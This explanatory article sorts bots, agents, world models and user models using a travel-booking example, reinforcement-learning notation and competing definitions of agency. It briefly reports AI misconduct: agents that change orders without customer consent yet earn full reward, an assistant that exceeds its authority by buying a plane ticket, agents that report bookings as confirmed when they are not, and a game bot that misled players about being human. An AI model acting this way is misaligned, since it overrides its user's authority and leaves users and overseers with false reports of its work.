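# AI agents, bots, world models and user models: how they are told apart and where the distinctions fail

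## The four kinds of system and the loop they share

Bots, agents, world models and user models are kinds of software whose names overlap in everyday use. A bot performs actions automatically, often through an account, and need not have a goal or any intelligence. An agent selects actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal. A world model predicts how the state of an environment changes or, in the strict sense, how actions change it. A user model represents one person's traits, preferences or behaviour so that other software can predict or serve that person. These are working definitions, because researchers disagree about how much a system must do to count as an agent and what a world model must predict.

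Journalists and companies use the terms more loosely. CNA Luxury's *What Is agentic AI*, a guide for travellers, applies "agentic AI", "bot" and "personal assistant" to the same sort of booking tool within a few paragraphs. Travel is a good example for distinguishing the terms, because each kind of software does a different job there.

### One travel service in five versions

Imagine a company that sells flights and has built five pieces of software.

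The simplest is the bot, a script that checks the fare from New York to Seattle once an hour and posts an alert on a social media account whenever it is below $250. The company also runs a chatbot, which only answers questions about baggage or visas. The company's booking system is the agent. When a customer types "get me to Seattle on Friday for under $300", it searches for flights, picks one, books it and pays.

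The other two systems don't make bookings. A fare predictor is a world model of a small part of the airline market. It estimates how prices respond to sales, such as what a seat will cost tomorrow if the company buys ten seats on the same flight today. A traveller profile is a user model. It records that a customer named Dana likes aisle seats, dislikes early departures and will pay extra to fly direct.

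The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a working booking agent from the firm Booked AI. The agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight on a major airline without the customer leaving the conversation. The customer first approved the flight and the amount, and the payment would have failed if the details had not matched that approval.

### The loop, step by step

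Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, supplies a notation that fits all five versions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, divides any such situation into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. The two interact in steps:

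1. The environment is in some **state** s. For the booking agent this includes the seats left on each flight, the fares, and what the customer wants.
2. The agent receives an **observation** o, the part of the state that it can see, such as a page of search results or the customer's latest message.
3. The agent's **policy** π, the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next, gives a probability to each possible action.
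4. The agent takes an **action** a: it runs a search, asks a question or books a seat.
5. The environment moves to a new state s' with **transition probability** P(s' | s, a), which reads "the probability of s', given that the state was s and the action was a".
6. The environment may return a **reward** r, a number that scores the step against the **goal**. Then the loop starts again.

In the chapter's basic version, the agent sees the whole state, but a booking agent never does. When part of the state is hidden, researchers call the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, and the policy has to work from the history of observations and actions so far. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses online shopping as an example. The observation is the current web page together with the task instruction, the action is a text command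 to search or click a button, and the environment returns the next page.

The following invented figures illustrate transition probabilities for a fare that is either low ($200) or high ($300).

| Fare today | Action today | Chance of low fare tomorrow | Chance of high fare tomorrow | Average fare tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Book nothing | 0.7 | 0.3 | $230 |
| Low | Book one seat | 0.6 | 0.4 | $240 |
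| Low | Book ten seats | 0.1 | 0.9 | $290 |
| High | Book nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | $280 |

The top three rows start from the same state and differ only in the action, and the forecast changes with it, which is why a appears in P(s' | s, a). A traveller who needs one seat can also use the figures to decide when to book. At the low fare she should book, because waiting a day costs her $30 more on average. At the high fare she should wait, which saves her $20 on average. The rule "book when low, wait when high" is a complete policy, even though it contains no probabilities. The table gives forecasts without any instruction to book, so a company could own either the table or the policy without the other.

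*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) implements the whole loop to test customer-service agents. Its airline half has a database of 300 flights, 500 users and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can read and change only through a fixed set of commands. The same command in the same state always has the same result, so the database's transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. A second language model plays the customer and words its replies differently from run to run. When the conversation ends, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages gave the customer the necessary information, and 0 otherwise.

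A reward of this sort expresses a goal as a number, and it can do so inaccurately. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn the full reward after changing an order without the customer's explicit consent, which their rules forbid. The opposite happened on the successor to their test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but failed the task as written. Rewards are also used mainly in training and testing. A deployed booking agent can run without a score, in which case its goal is the customer's request, which it receives as part of the observation.

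The line between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places whatever the agent cannot change at will in the environment, so even a robot's motors usually count as part of it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) applies the same rule to software and puts an agent's tools in the environment. For the travel service, the environment includes the airline's reservation system, the payment processor and the customer.

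Whether a chatbot acts on its environment depends on whether that environment includes the person reading its answers. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) distinguish text, which they say leaves the environment's state unchanged, from tool commands, which fetch information or change something. In τ-bench, however, the environment includes a simulated customer, so a message to the customer is an action. It changes the customer's state, and the customer may reply by asking to cancel a second flight.

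Each version of the travel service now has a place in the loop.

| Version | Label | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fare-alert script | Bot | A fixed policy with one kind of observation (the fare) and one kind of action (a post) |
| Question answerer | Chatbot | A policy whose only actions are text |
| Booking system | Agent | A policy that goes round the loop many times towards the customer's goal |
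| Fare predictor | World model | An estimate of the transition probabilities |
| Traveller profile | User model | An estimate of the part of the state that concerns one customer |

The fare predictor and Dana's profile have no effect until a policy uses them. They are also more alike than their names suggest. Dana is part of the booking agent's environment, so a profile that can forecast how she will answer an offer predicts part of that environment, just as the fare predictor does when it forecasts market fares.

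Zhang and colleagues describe the usual training of a chat model on human preferences as a loop that runs once per episode, with one prompt, one response and one score. An episode of agent training has many steps. The single pass describes how chat models are trained better than how people use them, since a conversation with a chatbot can go on for hours.

### How text becomes action

In most agents now on sale, a language model selects the actions. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one short piece at a time. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that the model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop. It answers one prompt and stops. Asked to book a flight, it can write "your flight is booked" without sending anything to the airline.

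A tool call closes part of that gap. It is model output in a fixed format that names an operation and supplies the details, such as a flight search with an origin, a destination and a date. The developer lists the available operations in the text that goes to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model only emits the request; other code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. For some tools, such as web search, that code runs on Anthropic's servers, but for most it runs on the customer's. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange with a question about the weather in Paris. The model outputs a call with "Paris" as the location, the application looks up the temperature and sends it to the model in a second request, and the model puts it into a sentence.

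The scaffold is the ordinary software that does this work around the model. It gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop to act in. Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and calls the part that runs the loop a "harness", while Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. One word is enough for present purposes. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about robots, reduces the loop to a few lines of code, and the same lines would serve for Dana's trip:

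1. The scaffold puts together a text that contains the company's instructions, the list of tools, Dana's profile and her request.
2. The model outputs a call to search for Friday flights to Seattle.
3. The scaffold runs the search and appends the results, say one flight at 6 a.m. for $240 and one at 10 a.m. for $280.
4. The scaffold sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model, which outputs a call to book the later flight.
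5. The scaffold makes the booking and appends the reservation number.
6. The model outputs an ordinary sentence with no tool call in it. The scaffold takes this as the end of the task and shows Dana the sentence.

In the same notation, the airline's database holds part of the state s, each tool call is an action a, each result is the next observation o, and the growing text is the history. The model needs no memory of its own because the scaffold gives it the full history every time.

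The finished agent's policy therefore depends on more than the model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* expresses it as π_overall = f(π_LLM, π_scaffold), where π_LLM comes from the language model and π_scaffold comes from the prompts, tool-call routing and memory management. If the company changes the scaffold but keeps the model, Dana may get a different flight.

What the model writes can also differ from what has happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports success at the end of a conversation, though it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Customers have this problem too. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) warns that assistants can show a booking as "confirmed" while it is still pending.

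### One product, several labels

Products are hard to sort into bots, agents, world models and user models because these labels name properties, and a single product can have all of them. Knowing that a product runs on a language model does little to show which labels apply, because the same kind of model can fill almost any place in the loop. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a small language model plays the environment, so that another model can practise calling tools without any real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and kept the agent and the reward the same.

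Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, combines several of the properties in one product. It answers questions about a trip, as a chatbot does. Byers (2026) announced in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* that it would also track flight prices for the user, as the fare-alert script does. Android Authority reports that in the United States it lets people choose a hotel room and pay for it through Google Pay. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes itineraries that draw on the hotel booking in a person's Gmail and on old holiday photographs, which requires some representation of the person. If AI Mode also used the fare predictor from the example, it would contain all four kinds of system.

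A label may fit a system for one task but not for another. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (2026) reports that AI Mode completes hotel bookings but not flight bookings, so the label "agent" fits it for the first task but not the second. It is more useful to ask, for each component and task, whether the component selects actions, whether it does so towards a goal, whether it predicts, and whether the prediction concerns a market or a person.

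A company's own description is a poor guide to the answers. The Indian travel agency Ixigo advertises an assistant called Tara that "gets things done for you". In The Business Times' *Last to board*, a reporter asked Tara for a trip to the first two days of a conference in Mumbai on a budget of 50,000 rupees. Tara offered flights a week too early, then left the reporter to select the flight, enter the passenger details, choose the seats and pay. Ixigo's co-founder Rajnish Kumar said travellers still want to approve the key decisions themselves. He attributed the wrong dates to the company's decision to limit Tara to a few sources of information, which is a setting in the scaffold. Ixigo could presumably correct the dates by adding a source, without changing the language model.

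## Definitions of an AI agent and where they leave bots

Defining an agent as a system that selects actions in an environment to pursue a goal leaves open whether the goal must be the system's own, whether the system must pursue it for some time, and whether a programmer can have written out every step beforehand. Researchers have disagreed on these points since the 1990s. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven published definitions, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalogue of deployed systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted.

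The definitions are easier to follow as a series in which each writer adds a condition to exclude something that a looser definition included.

### Acting, and acting on an agenda

In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), an agent is whatever one can regard as sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. This is the loosest of the influential definitions. Franklin and Graesser objected in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) that every program could qualify under it. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, a payroll program senses when it reads the hours worked and acts when it prints the cheques.

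In a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote, Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, cites their book for a stricter version with five characteristics: operating autonomously, perceiving, persisting over time, adapting to change, and creating and pursuing goals. A writer who says "agent in Russell and Norvig's sense" could therefore mean either version.

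Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of an agent that would exclude a payroll program. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails the last condition because printing cheques does not normally change the hours it reads next month. It also fails the condition about time, because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. Franklin and Graesser accept a goal that a designer built in as the agent's "own agenda".

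A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because it measures the room, switches the heating, and then measures air that its own action has warmed. They accepted this as a consequence of a definition broad enough to cover bacteria and schoolteachers, to which others could add requirements for their own purposes.

They also argued that whether something is an agent depends on its circumstances. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. A spell checker that runs on command is typically not an agent, but one that monitors a person's typing and corrects errors as they appear might be.

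### Taking the initiative

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, set a higher bar with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system works without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
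- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative towards a goal and does more than respond to events.

Pro-activeness is the main addition. Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate it with an imagined digital assistant that is notified that a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts comparing travel options before the user asks. A thermostat reacts just as promptly, but it never takes this kind of initiative.

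Wooldridge and Jennings call these four properties the *weak* notion of agency. The stronger notion, common among AI researchers at the time, adds that people describe or build the system in terms of belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. But such descriptions fit almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently treat as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but useless, because everyone already understands how the switch works. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires terms such as belief and intention. That makes agency depend partly on how much the observer knows about the mechanism, a weakness that later causal and Bayesian tests are meant to address.

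Wooldridge's usage later changed, so his texts support different answers about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Intelligent Agents*, the slides for his textbook on multi-agent systems, counts both a thermostat and a Unix program that announces new mail as agents, though "trivial" ones. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) explain that they are trivial because their decision making is trivial. In the slides, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability distinguish *intelligent* agents from other agents.

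### Steps that nobody wrote in advance

Another condition became prominent with language models. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic systems as ones whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". A script can run for ten years and still fail this condition, because its programmer wrote down every response. The paper's example of a system that would meet it is an assistant that, when asked "help me bake a good chocolate cake tonight", works out the ingredients, finds sellers, and has everything delivered with a printed recipe.

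Shavit and colleagues treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree and see no clear line between agents and a model such as GPT-4. They give it four components: how complex the goals are, how complex the environment is, how well the system adapts to surprises, and how far it can work without human intervention. They distinguish agenticness from consciousness and from how well a system performs a given task, though they add that better performance may allow a system to act as an agent where it previously could not.

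Anthropic instead distinguishes agents from workflows by what controls the steps. In a workflow, code written in advance determines when the language model and its tools run, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. The travel company from the previous section could build its booking service either way. In a workflow, the company's code would always search for flights, pass the results to the model, and book whichever flight the model picks. In an agent, the model would have search, booking and messaging tools and would choose which to call next and when to stop.

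The workflow and the agent might book the same seat on an easy request, but they differ when the search for Friday flights finds nothing. The workflow can only follow a branch that a programmer wrote for that case, while the agent can try Thursday evening or ask Dana whether she would leave on Saturday. In the earlier notation, π_scaffold determines the order of the steps in the workflow, and π_LLM determines it in the agent. Many real systems will mix the two, with code that fixes the first steps and leaves the rest to the model.

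The programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent" on his weblog, reached a similar but shorter definition: large language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". One can largely check whether a system meets it by reading the scaffold. The definition excludes most of what researchers called agents before 2022. Shavit and colleagues, for example, give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an earlier agentic system, though it contained no language model. Willison offers his definition only for the field of language models, so it does not directly contradict theirs.

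In September 2025 Willison wrote that the term "agent" might be settled enough to use. A month later he found that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it to mean a system that one could hire like an employee or an intern, which Karpathy expected to take about a decade. Willison had just accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" because of programs that write and run code in a loop. Much of their apparent disagreement about progress came from their different definitions.

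Sources disagree about the meaning of "agentic" as well as "agent". Anthropic uses "agentic systems" for both workflows and agents. Shavit and colleagues reserve "agentic AI systems" for those with a high degree of agenticness. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which summarises its report *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), says that "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work for long periods. A fixed workflow with one model is agentic only in Anthropic's usage.

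### Acting on someone's behalf

Outside computing, an agent is often a person who represents someone else, such as a lawyer or estate agent. Franklin and Graesser noticed that definitions of software agents draw on both this meaning and the plainer "one who acts". In IBM's definition from the 1990s, an agent works on behalf of a user with some independence. In October 2025, Willison found the same mixture in OpenAI's press material, which defined an agent as a system that does work independently "on behalf of the user".

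The engineering sense of "agent" describes what a system does, while the legal sense describes a relationship in which a principal authorises an agent to act for them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that agency law limits the agent's authority, imposes a duty of loyalty to the principal and duties to disclose information, and sets rules for passing the work on to a subagent. They recommend this body of law as a framework for thinking about AI agents, which does not imply that software already owes anyone these duties.

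A system can be an agent in the engineering sense while exceeding its authority. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The assistant still counts as an agent because it selected actions and pursued a goal, however badly. Observing how it selects actions cannot show whether the purchase binds the user. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm of this kind, so that the software is never the only party to blame.

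A person can also be an agent in the legal sense but not in the engineering sense. Franklin and Graesser reasoned that anyone who acts in place of another must at least act, so every legal agent is also an engineering one. That holds for their own broad definition but fails for stricter ones. Foner (1993), in *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, required an agent to learn how its user likes things done. He pointed out that a human travel agent who has never met him has no record of when he likes to fly or on which airline. By that measure, he wrote, the travel agent is only a somewhat friendlier interface to the reservation system.

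### What "bot" means

Foner also gives an early account of the word "bot". In the text-based online games he studied, players used it as slang for a robot, a program that took part in the game's world. His main example, Julia, ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected to the game as a human player would. It mapped the rooms, gave directions, carried messages between players who were online at different times, and repeated gossip.

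Foner considered Julia an agent as well, but for different reasons. It spent most of its time exploring the maze without instructions, and it remembered facts about individual players. It was a bot because a program was operating a character. A far simpler program with a few canned replies would also have been a bot in that position. Foner said that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a therapist in conversation, was not an agent because it had no autonomy, could not adapt to a user, and was not useful for any task. Human-sounding conversation was therefore not enough to make a program an agent, nor was it required.

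Julia also misled players about whether it was a person. Foner thought the risk was small because little was at stake in a game. California's legislature addressed cases with higher stakes in Senate Bill 1001, which took effect in July 2019. The statute defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or other actions come entirely, or almost entirely, from something other than a person. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to encourage a purchase or influence a vote by deceiving them about the content of the communication. People who use a bot are not liable if they disclose clearly and conspicuously that it is one.

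That definition does not depend on goals, learning or intelligence. The travel company's fare-alert account is a bot because a script writes all its posts. Suppose the company gave the account the name and photograph of an invented bargain hunter, who claimed to have flown on the advertised flights and urged followers to book. The company would have to disclose that the account was a bot. The statute would not cover an employee who typed the same false claims by hand, though other consumer law might. The statute would not cover Julia either, because Julia's pretence was not aimed at a sale or a vote.

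### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five systems. The thermostat switches on the heating when a room is cold. The posting bot is the fare-alert script, the stand-alone chatbot answers questions without tools, and the coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. The fare predictor returns a forecast on request. Franklin and Graesser classified the thermostat themselves. Most other entries come from applying a definition's wording to a case its writers did not discuss.

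| Definition | Thermostat | Posting bot | Stand-alone chatbot | Coding agent | Fare predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Franklin and Graesser: own agenda, over time, with feedback | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings: autonomous, social, reactive, pro-active | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shavit and colleagues: degree of agenticness | Very low | Very low | Some | High | Very low |
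| Anthropic and Willison: model directs its tools | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| California's statute: is it a bot? | No | Yes | Unclear | Depends | No |

A **thermostat** counts as an agent under two of the definitions. One requires only sensing and acting, and Franklin and Graesser's adds feedback and a built-in aim. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition excludes it because it takes no initiative and communicates with nobody. Its manufacturer fixed its behaviour in advance, which puts it near the bottom of Shavit and colleagues' scale. It has no language model and no online account.

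Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent admits a thermostat but excludes a bot that posts fare alerts. A thermostat changes the temperature it measures, whereas a post does not normally change the fare that the script reads next. If the account had so many followers that each alert sold out the cheap seats, fares would rise after every post, and the script would meet the feedback condition without any change to its code. It would still lack the initiative that Wooldridge and Jennings require and the unscripted behaviour that Shavit and colleagues look for. The script meets the Californian definition of a bot in either case, because that definition requires only automation and an account.

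**Stand-alone chatbot.** Russell and Norvig's definition covers it only if the person reading counts as part of the environment, as the simulated customer does in τ-bench. It meets Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition because its replies influence what the person types next. But they also require that an agent need nobody to feed it input, and a chatbot waits for each question. That waiting also counts against it under Wooldridge and Jennings's definition. Shavit and colleagues would count it as agentic to some degree, because a system that can answer questions on both programming and law handles more complex goals than one that only sorts text into those two categories. Anthropic's and Willison's definitions require tools, which it lacks. Its status in California is unclear because the statute uses the word "account", and a chat window on a company's website may not be one.

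A coding agent fits all the definitions of an agent. It changes files, observes the results, and continues until it stops itself. This is close to how Franklin and Graesser describe a software agent once someone has started it. A strict reader of Wooldridge and Jennings might object that it takes the initiative only within a task that a person has set. Under California's definition, it is a bot only if it operates an online account, for example by posting its own replies on a public code-sharing site. A coding agent that just works on a programmer's laptop is not a bot in this sense.

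Russell and Norvig's definition covers the fare predictor only if returning a forecast counts as acting. Otherwise the predictor resembles the payroll program, which produces an output and stops. If the company buys seats because of a forecast, it may change the fares that the predictor reads later, but the predictor still has no agenda of its own and runs only when someone calls it.

Bots and agents therefore overlap, but neither group contains the other. Julia was both a bot and an agent, while the posting bot is not an agent under most definitions and the coding agent on a laptop is not a bot.

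### Whether the word is still useful

Bent argues that "agent" is now used so broadly that it causes harm. Two papers at the same conference in 2024 had the word in their titles, one for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and the other for systems that learned from rewards to play games such as hide and seek. Developers of tests for agents each build in their own assumptions about what an agent is, so a good score on one test may be weak evidence of how a system would do on another. Bent also expects the confusion to spread to the public and to lawmakers.

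Under the proposed replacement, a system counts as an agent only if it has a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursues goals through several planned steps, and keeps a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that qualify then get a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Bent rates an AI assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and makes calls as intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at the threshold. A robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold for interaction and goals but intermediate for coherence over time, because it stores a map and its cleaning history.

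The complaint is old. In 1993 Foner objected to a file-finding program being sold as "the first intelligent agent for the Macintosh". Two years later Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent quotes that warning and accepts that the ambiguity goes back fifty years, so "diluted" is an odd word for it. Research on agents has still grown enormously over that period. Bent shows convincingly that people use the word differently, but gives no example of this preventing others from reproducing an experiment or causing a law to go wrong.

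Wooldridge and Jennings also gave the main reply, that people building useful systems need not agree on terminology. Shavit and colleagues strengthen this reply by treating agenticness as a property with stated components, and they expect many or all of their safety practices to apply under other definitions too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe systems along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Bent wants dimensions too, so the disagreement is over the minimum requirements for an agent.

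Bent's three minimum requirements are the weaker half of the proposal. Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from fixed rules, partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of the requirements, and Bent counts the robot vacuum as an agent while saying it cannot improve with experience. Chatbots are also hard to classify. Bent excludes simple ones, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include a stand-alone version of ChatGPT among their four examples of agentic systems. Bent's threshold also depends on words such as "meaningfully", and Bent leaves the measurements that would settle borderline cases to future research.

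Some purposes, such as deciding whether a catalogue includes a system or a statute applies to it, need a yes-or-no definition. *The AI Agent Index* shows that this is possible without agreement across the field, since its compilers wrote and published their own criteria for inclusion. A definition written for one purpose can suit that purpose better than a general one, as California's definition of a bot does by ignoring intelligence.

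A loose term is enough, then, if people state its dimensions, but often they don't. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume that everyone else shares their definition. Bent's most practical recommendation is that researchers and test developers say which dimensions they mean and to what degree. This deals with the problem and does not depend on the minimum requirements. The travel company, for example, would replace "our AI agent" with something like "a system that chooses its own searches, can spend up to $300, and needs the customer's approval before it pays".

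## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent

Most of the definitions in the previous section require a system to pursue a goal, but they leave the observer to judge whether it does. Several researchers have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as an agent when that is the best way to predict its behaviour.

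### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. In the physical stance, an observer predicts from the laws of physics and the system's materials. In the design stance, the observer predicts from what a designer built the system to do. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires.

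Suppose the travel company's booking agent finds no Friday flights to Seattle. Nobody could predict its next step by reading the billions of numbers inside its language model. But someone who assumes it wants to get Dana to Seattle cheaply can guess that it will look for flights on Thursday evening or ask her about Saturday. The same assumption is unnecessary for the fare-alert script, because a person can predict every post from one line of its code.

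*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's own cases. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The paper adds the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

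Philosophers disagree about what such predictive success proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to an AI system is useful, that is at least good evidence that the system is an intentional agent. It also reports the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which would count against its having beliefs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, replies that a language model's apparent intentions are derived and that drawing an output at random from a set of probabilities is not choosing. Keshet is concerned with moral responsibility, which on this view requires a system to own its commitments. The formal tests measure only whether a goal explains behaviour, so a system could pass all of them without being responsible for anything.

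### Weighing a goal against a fixed rule

Orseau and colleagues convert the physical and intentional stances into two hypotheses. A *device* follows a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, perhaps with some random errors. An *agent* usually picks whichever action best serves some goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, then compares them:

odds of agent after watching = odds before × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

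In an invented example, a robot has to reach a charging point in six unfamiliar room layouts. In each layout it can make one of four moves, and it makes the best one every time. If the robot seeks the charger and picks the best move 90% of the time, the probability of six best moves is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If it follows a table of random moves, the probability is (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024. The first probability is about 2,177 times the second, so an observer who began with odds of 100 to 1 against agency ends with odds of about 22 to 1 in favour.

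Suppose that in all six layouts a lamp lit up on the side of the best move. A device with the rule "move towards the lamp" and the same 10% error rate would also make these six moves with a probability of 0.53. If the observer compares the goal with this device, the ratio falls to 1 and the odds go back to 1 to 100, even though the robot's moves are the same. The first ratio was high because the observer had compared the goal with a very weak alternative.

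The result also depends on how plausible the observer finds lamp-following beforehand. If one device in a hundred follows the lamp and the rest are random tables, the device side as a whole has a probability of about 0.0056. The ratio is then about 96, which leaves the odds close to even.

More layouts of the same kind would not help, because both hypotheses predict the same moves. The observer needs a layout in which the lamp points the wrong way. If the robot ignores the lamp and makes the best move, that move had a probability of 0.9 under the goal hypothesis and 0.033 under the lamp hypothesis (a third of the 10% error rate). Each such move multiplies the odds in favor of the goal hypothesis by 27, so two of them would change odds of 1 to 100 into about 7 to 1.

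Orseau and colleagues ran the comparison on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices choose each move based on the triangle's last move and what is in front of it, which allows over 100 trillion rules. Their agents seek one of the balloons. In the table, a lower score means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

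| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

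Two of these results depend heavily on which hypotheses Orseau and colleagues admitted. They describe the wall-follower as a system without purposes, but their list of goals contained only balloons, so the calculation could not have found a goal such as "avoid walls". The triangle that switched goals partway counts as an agent only because they allowed such switches. With a single goal for the whole route, its agent score is 92.1 and it is classified as a device.

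A larger set of hypotheses doesn't remove this dependence. Orseau and colleagues consider admitting every rule that a computer could run, with more weight on the shorter ones. One of those rules simulates agents, so a device hypothesis can always imitate an agent hypothesis by adding a fixed length to the program. This limits how strong the evidence for agency can become, however long the observer watches. If slow programs are penalised, almost everything may instead look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest a way to offset this. They call the resulting probability subjective and put the word "relative" in their subtitle.

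### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make experiments part of the definition of an agent. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. They object that the Bayesian comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe may look as if it were optimising something, but it would not adjust if someone widened the pipe.

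Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. Its best choice is to go right. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, and lets it learn this over many trials. A mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left, while a mouse that goes right out of habit will keep choosing right.

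To generalise the example, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph with two layers. Ordinary variables record what happens on one occasion, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable has a *mechanism* variable that determines how it depends on its causes. Examples are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An arrow between two mechanisms means that changing one changes the other when the experimenter holds everything else fixed, and arrows into the decision rule indicate an agent.

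For the booking agent, the ordinary variables are the command it sends, the reservation that results, and whether the trip suits Dana. The test has four steps:

1. **Change what the commands do.** The airline alters its system so that "book" only holds a seat and "confirm" buys it, and the travel company updates the tool description. If the agent switches to "confirm", an arrow runs from the reservation mechanism to its policy.
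2. **Change what suits Dana.** She now wants Saturday. If the agent books Saturday, an arrow runs from her wishes to its policy.
3. **Make the reservation irrelevant.** Her employer will fly her to Seattle whatever the agent books. If the agent then stops adjusting to changes in the commands, the reservation was only a means to an end.
4. **Make the commands irrelevant.** The airline's system ignores everything the agent sends. If the agent stops adjusting to Dana's wishes, it had been adjusting for the sake of its effect on the trip.

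With these results, the command is a decision and Dana's satisfaction is the goal. A real language model might well fail the fourth step by searching for Saturday flights despite having information that the system doesn't work. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph, but the proof assumes that agents choose optimally and never switch policies without a reason.

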